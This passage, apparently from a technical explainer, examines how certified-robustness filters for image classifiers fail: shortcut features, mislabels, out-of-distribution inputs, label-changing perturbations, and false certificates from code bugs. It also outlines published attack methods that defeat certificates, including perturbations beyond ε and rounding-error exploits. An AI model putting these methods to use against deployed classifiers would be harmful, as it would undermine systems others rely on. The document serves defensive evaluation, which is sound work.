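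A certificate doesn't expose this mistake, because removing the ball takes a much larger change than ε. Suppose the ball covers 36 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, and painting over it changes each of their 108 colour values by 0.3. The L2 distance is 0.3 × √108, or about 3.1, which is about 22 times 36/255, an ε that researchers often use to certify CIFAR-10 networks. Every image within 36/255 of the original still shows the ball, so the network can return "dog" for all of them.

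Mangal and colleagues call a network conceptually sound if it relies on features that people would recognise as appropriate. They argue that such a network must be robust, since a network that changes its answer because of meaningless noise is relying on something irrelevant. But robustness isn't enough, because a network could ignore all such noise and still rely on an inappropriate feature, such as the tennis ball.

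Mislabelled training data can have the same effect. In the one-number classifier, the true class changes at 0.5 and the learned threshold is 0.6946. If someone had labelled the training example at 0.7 as class 0, a threshold halfway between 0.7 and 1.0 would be at 0.85. The classifier would misclassify inputs between 0.5 and 0.85, and every error below 0.80 would be certified at ε = 0.05. If the inputs are evenly spread, 86% of the errors would be certified, compared with 74% when the labels are right.

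The evidence that systematic errors are common among certified misclassified inputs is indirect. For example, the boosted trees on the Sensorless data were about as stable on their errors as on their correct predictions, and Traub and colleagues found ambiguous or mislabelled images among the most confident errors on CIFAR-10.

Some certified errors may be correct predictions on mislabelled inputs. If a test image of a cat carries the label "dog" and the network returns "cat" with a certificate, the evaluation counts the input as a certified error. The evaluation also counts real errors as correct predictions when the same labelling mistake runs through both the training and the test data. The operator should therefore look at the certified errors before drawing conclusions from their number.

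Raising ε removes only the errors near the edge of the wrong region. If that region is wide, the filter may reject most correct predictions before it rejects the errors deeper inside. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably learn the same shortcut, so its agreement would be weak evidence that a prediction is correct. The most direct remedy is new data, such as correctly labelled photographs of cats with tennis balls. A group of certified errors that share the same wrong class can help the operator identify which photographs are missing.

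### Inputs from outside the training distribution

An ordinary classifier returns one of its classes even for an input that belongs to none of them. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, might label a photograph of a house number "truck". Any label would be wrong, but the prediction could still be very stable.

For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), the input (1, 1) has a radius of 1.4. The input (100, 100) has a score of 700 and a radius of 140, even if the training data contained nothing like it. When radii grow with distance from the familiar inputs, raising ε rejects familiar inputs before unfamiliar ones.

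An operator might add a detector that checks whether an input resembles the training data, but the detector can also give a wrong answer that stays the same under small changes to the input. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested detectors based on four Dirichlet-based uncertainty models. These models output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, whereas an ordinary network outputs one set. A wide distribution suggests an unfamiliar input. The researchers set a threshold on the width to classify inputs as "inside" or "outside", then certified these decisions with randomized smoothing.

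The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. The table gives results at a noise level of σ = 0.1 for models trained normally and for models trained on images with random noise added.

| Model | Training | CIFAR-10, certified "inside" (correct) | CIFAR-10, certified "outside" (wrong) | SVHN, certified "outside" (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
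| PriorNet | ordinary | 83.2% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| PriorNet | with noise | 1.5% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| PostNet | ordinary | 23.6% | 74.9% | 99.3% |
| PostNet | with noise | 63.3% | 35.7% | 93.4% |
| DDNet | ordinary | 63.7% | 35.1% | 27.9% |
| DDNet | with noise | 68.6% | 29.9% | 86.3% |
| EvNet | ordinary | 53.2% | 43.0% | 54.9% |
| EvNet | with noise | 58.9% | 39.5% | 92.9% |

The paper doesn't specify which dataset its percentages of misclassified but certified inputs cover. They are probably for CIFAR-10 only, because adding them to the CIFAR-10 percentages of correctly classified and certified inputs gives nearly 100%. The totals are apparently that high because any radius above zero counted as a certificate.

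How well a filter with a fixed ε works depends on the sizes of the certified radii. For PriorNet with ordinary training, the mean radius at σ = 0.1 was 0.26 for correct decisions on CIFAR-10 images and 0.13 for wrong ones, so a larger ε would remove mostly wrong decisions. But at σ = 0.5, PostNet classified every CIFAR-10 image as "outside", with a mean radius of 1.30, and no ε could separate correct decisions from wrong ones. With ordinary training, the answer a model gave more often usually had the larger mean radius, whether or not it was correct.

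Accepting an unfamiliar image as a familiar one is the more dangerous mistake for the operator. Kopetzki and colleagues don't list these mistakes separately, but the ordinary PriorNet gave a certified "outside" to only 3.7% of the house numbers, so up to 96.3% may have received a certified "inside". PriorNet was the only one of the four models trained with examples from outside the distribution, but those examples came from CIFAR-100 and did not prepare it for house numbers.

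Kopetzki and colleagues tried three forms of robust training, adding images altered to change the predicted class, images altered to change the uncertainty measure, or images with random noise. None consistently reduced the share of decisions that were certified but wrong. They consider such decisions worse than adversarial examples. Their results for four models and three noise levels allow 36 comparisons with ordinary training. The share rose in 22, fell in 11 and stayed the same in three.

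Training with noise looks better when the house numbers are counted too. For PostNet, it cut the certified errors on CIFAR-10 from 74.9% to 35.7%, while the share of house numbers with a certified "outside" fell only from 99.3% to 93.4%. With both datasets weighted equally, the share of decisions that were correct and certified rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and noise level. Some gains were small. PriorNet went from labelling almost everything "inside" to almost everything "outside", which raised its share at σ = 0.1 only from 43% to about 50%.

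A detector may still be a useful second check for inputs that nobody has tampered with, but it is much less useful against an attacker. When Kopetzki and colleagues altered the house numbers by an L2 distance of up to 0.2, the area under PostNet's precision–recall curve, which measures how well it separates the two collections, fell from 81.8% to 40.7%. New training data can help if it includes the kinds of unfamiliar input that the system will receive.

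### Changes that alter the true label

A certificate covers every image within ε of the input, including any with a different true label. A larger ε is more likely to include such images. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an L-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey rectangle. If a classifier is certified at 0.5 on both a 3 and an 8, it must give both the same class as the rectangle, so it misclassifies at least one of them. The same is true for any two images of different classes.

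The conflict can start at smaller distances. On MNIST, it starts at about ε = 0.37, half the distance between the closest training images with different labels. Even a change of 0.3 can add faint grey strokes to the left side of a 3, which may make it look like an 8.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to MNIST digits, aiming to change the class a person sees without changing the network's answer. Human labellers put altered digits in a new class, while the networks kept the old one. Some of these networks were provably stable against changes of that size. The researchers call this excessive invariance and argue that training a network to resist ordinary adversarial examples can make this problem worse.

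An altered digit can also pass the filter. If the original has a robustness radius of R and the altered version is a distance d away, the altered version has a radius of at least R − d, because every point within R − d of it is within R of the original. Suppose a network gives the same label to everything within 0.45 of an image of a 3, and someone alters the image by 0.3 so that it looks like an 8. The network still labels it "3" and gives that label to everything within at least 0.15 of the altered image, so the wrong answer passes an exact filter at ε = 0.1.

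A filter with a larger ε might reject this image. But if the operator then tries to regain coverage by training the network to be stable over larger distances, the altered image may pass again. It is safer to measure the distances between classes and train for stability only over distances at which the true label doesn't change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the related point that a certified radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know whether a ball of that radius contains every image in the collection or only one.

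The problem doesn't arise in many evaluations because the distances are small. Tobler and colleagues certified MNIST images at an L2 distance of 0.3, which is too small to change even one pixel by a third of its range. By contrast, Ranzato and Zanella certified their genetically trained trees on MNIST against changes of up to 30.2% of the input range in every pixel, which is enough to draw faint strokes.

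The value of certified accuracy also depends on the true label staying constant. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under any attack of size up to ε. Apart from sampling error, no such attack could push the accuracy of the LipNeXt network with a certified accuracy of 41.2% below that level. The proof assumes the classes are at least 2ε apart and the true label is constant within ε of each input. MNIST doesn't meet the first condition at ε = 0.4.

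A few grey strokes matter more to a person than a slight change in brightness everywhere, and a better measure of distance would reflect that. But Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can define similarity of meaning precisely enough for a proof. A second network could estimate it, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A human reviewer is a better second check, because the altered digit looks to a person like its new class. Training on labelled examples of altered digits would also help, by showing the network where its answer should change.

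### Manipulation beyond the certified distance

The filter's guarantee against adversarial examples assumes that the attacker changed the original input by no more than ε. An attacker who makes a larger change can produce a misclassified input that still has a valid certificate.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made such changes while keeping the images natural-looking. Against smoothed classifiers, the less constrained version of their attack produced a wrong label for every validation image on which the classifier gave an answer. A more constrained version succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table gives the mean certified L2 radii of the original and manipulated images.

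| Data | Noise level σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The manipulated images had larger radii at every noise level on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the means were almost equal at σ = 0.25, and the manipulated images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher levels. Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack produced larger radii on average across the models and noise levels, but the ImageNet results at the two higher levels contradict this. They tried only ten of the possible wrong classes on ImageNet to save computing time, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

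Raising the threshold ε would have opposite effects on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, a threshold of 0.50 is above the mean radius of the natural images but a full standard deviation below that of the manipulated ones, so a higher threshold would remove natural images first. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the mean radius of natural images is more than a standard deviation above that of manipulated ones, so a higher threshold would mostly remove manipulated images.

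Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained for bound propagation. At an L-infinity distance of 2/255, nine small networks correctly classified and certified an average of 42.5% of the natural images, and misclassified and certified 46.1% of the manipulated ones. At 8/255, the averages were 27.9% and 33.1%. For eight larger networks, they were 46.1% and 50.2% at 2/255, and 28.8% and 32.7% at 8/255. The paper's text gives a success rate of only about 15% at 2/255, but its table implies a rate three times as high.

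Liu and colleagues believed that adversarial examples with large radii would be hard to find, but their experiments used attacks that try to change the predicted class and ignore the certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues reported that such attacks also obtained certificates less often from networks trained for bound propagation. An attacker who targets both the class and the certificate does much better. Nobody has shown that this would work on the small ordinary networks that Liu and colleagues tested, but the results make their belief an unsafe basis for a defence.

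An attacker may also use a different measure of distance. Cullen and colleagues derive a formula for converting a certificate from one measure to another. For CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, an L2 certificate at 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009, which is slightly more than two brightness levels out of 255. Changing every value by three levels moves the image outside the certified ball, though few people would notice. A small rotation or shift can do the same.

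Mangal and colleagues point out that a failed check guarantees nothing, and that an attacker can also make checks fail to reduce the system's usefulness. If an attacker alters many images to bring them near the decision boundary, the filter sends them all to the human reviewer.

A reviewer checking a sample of the accepted images could catch many manipulations like those of Ghiasi and colleagues, because the images still look like their original class. A labelled sample of ordinary inputs gives no protection, because the bound on selective risk doesn't hold under attack. The operator can also limit who may submit inputs, or collect them from sensors that an attacker can't easily reach.

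### False certificates

In all of these cases, the certificate is true because the prediction is stable within ε. A certifier can also issue a false certificate because of rounding errors or a bug in its code.

Rounding errors occur because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. The earlier Lipschitz certificate had a margin of 0.7 and K = √2, so its true radius is 0.7/√2, or 0.494975 to six decimal places. A computer that kept only three decimal places would store √2 as 1.414, divide, and return 0.495, which is slightly too large. A point at a distance between the true and computed radii could then receive a different class.

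Real computers keep many more digits, but Jin and colleagues showed that attackers can still exploit rounding errors. Their method finds the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, moves the input almost as far as the computed radius in that direction, and tries many nearby values that the computer can represent. In theory, no point inside a certified radius should change the class, but they found points that did for more than 50% of the inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier trained on MNIST, and up to 15% for a neural network.

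These rates count a point as inside the radius based on ordinary computer arithmetic, which can underestimate the size of a perturbation. Jin and colleagues therefore repeated the test using a guaranteed upper bound on that size. The success rates were lower but still above zero.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error grows with the number of values in the input and the number of calculations in the model. In the cases that Jin and colleagues exploited, the error ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and some attacks succeeded even after they subtracted 0.1 from the radius. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. With three decimal places, the limits for √2 are 1.414 and 1.415. Dividing 0.7 by the upper limit and rounding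 down gives a safe radius of 0.494.

Programming mistakes can cause larger errors. Tobler and colleagues traced the false certificates for inputs with equal scores to how the published code calculates the score of the reject output, ⊥. The code should leave only the predicted class out of the comparison with its rivals, but it left out every class that tied for the highest score. If all the scores are equal, no class remains and the score of ⊥ becomes minus infinity, so the network never rejects.

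Their example is a network with two classes whose decision boundary lies at the input 0. Both scores are 0 at that input, and the gap between them can change by up to 1.8 per unit of distance. The score of ⊥ should be 1.8ε, which is above 0 for any positive ε, so the network should reject the input. The faulty code certified the input at every radius, although its true robustness radius is zero. Similarly, the code could wrongly certify a tie between the two highest-scoring classes if all the others scored far lower. Exact ties are rare in ordinary data, but Tobler and colleagues could find inputs with equal scores for their MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by searching for them.

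The false certificates for the rescaled MNIST network had a different cause. The code estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weights and scaling the result back to length 1. It adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights are very small, this addition lowers the estimate significantly. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returned about 0.0000094, which makes the certified radii about 6% too large. With the smallest weights that the computer can store in the usual way, the estimate rounded to zero, and the code certified every prediction at every ε.

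Tobler and colleagues' certifier avoids these faults because it calculates with exact fractions and its code has a machine-checked proof. It certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code on the same network. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.30 percentage points. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but this is needed only once per network. The proof still has a gap, because it assumes that the network also calculates with exact numbers, whereas a network in use rounds its results.

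Increasing ε doesn't protect against code that certifies some inputs at every radius. Attacking a sample of certified predictions is a useful second check, since a single success within the certified distance proves that something is wrong. For ordinary errors, false certificates are less of a problem, because the bound on selective risk from fresh labelled data only requires that the filter and the source of inputs stay the same. An unsound certifier can still serve as a score, which may separate errors from correct predictions well or badly, but it no longer provides a guarantee against attackers.

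### The dispute over what certificates are worth

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security", while Mangal and colleagues defend research on certification. Both papers accept that a certificate at ε rules out a change of class within ε but doesn't prove the class correct. They disagree about how much that guarantee is worth when nobody knows what an attacker will do.

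Mangal and colleagues argue that systems where security matters must at least resist small pixel changes, because a system that fails against these can't be safe against stronger attacks. Certificates also end the cycle of new defences and new attacks. The methods can extend to some other kinds of change, such as rotation, where researchers can limit the angle instead of the pixel changes and certify every angle within that limit.

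Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge complaints that the usual model of an attacker is too weak, because a real attacker need not stay within ε, and too strong, because few real attackers control every pixel. The first complaint matters more to the operator, since the results of Ghiasi and colleagues depend on changes larger than ε.

Cullen and colleagues worry mainly about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its classifier is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for other protection. To the argument that some security is better than none, Cullen and colleagues reply that certificates can improve security, but they expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit, especially among people who don't know the technical limits. They offer no measurements to support this prediction about how organisations behave.

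They also warn that certificates can help attackers. The predicted class does not change within the certified radius, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip that region and search further out. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The operator can easily follow this advice, because her filter only needs to check whether a prediction passes.

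The papers come closest to contradicting each other on what a missing certificate means. Cullen and colleagues write that manipulated inputs may tend to have smaller certificates, but that this is "only a heuristic". They think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. The CIFAR-10 results of Ghiasi and colleagues support the doubt about the heuristic. The claim about missing certificates is harder to accept, because a certificate may be missing only because of a timeout, and most of the rejected predictions in the MNIST example were correct. The presence of a certificate, unlike its absence, does prove something if the attacker stays within ε.

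For ordinary errors, the operator can measure how stability relates to correctness, so she doesn't need a theorem linking them. Mangal and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained for robustness were more accurate on inputs where they were stable, which is consistent with the pass rates of most models that researchers have measured. Measuring pass rates would also show the operator that the certificate is uninformative in Cullen and colleagues' example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, because correctly classified and misclassified inputs would both pass 100% of the time.
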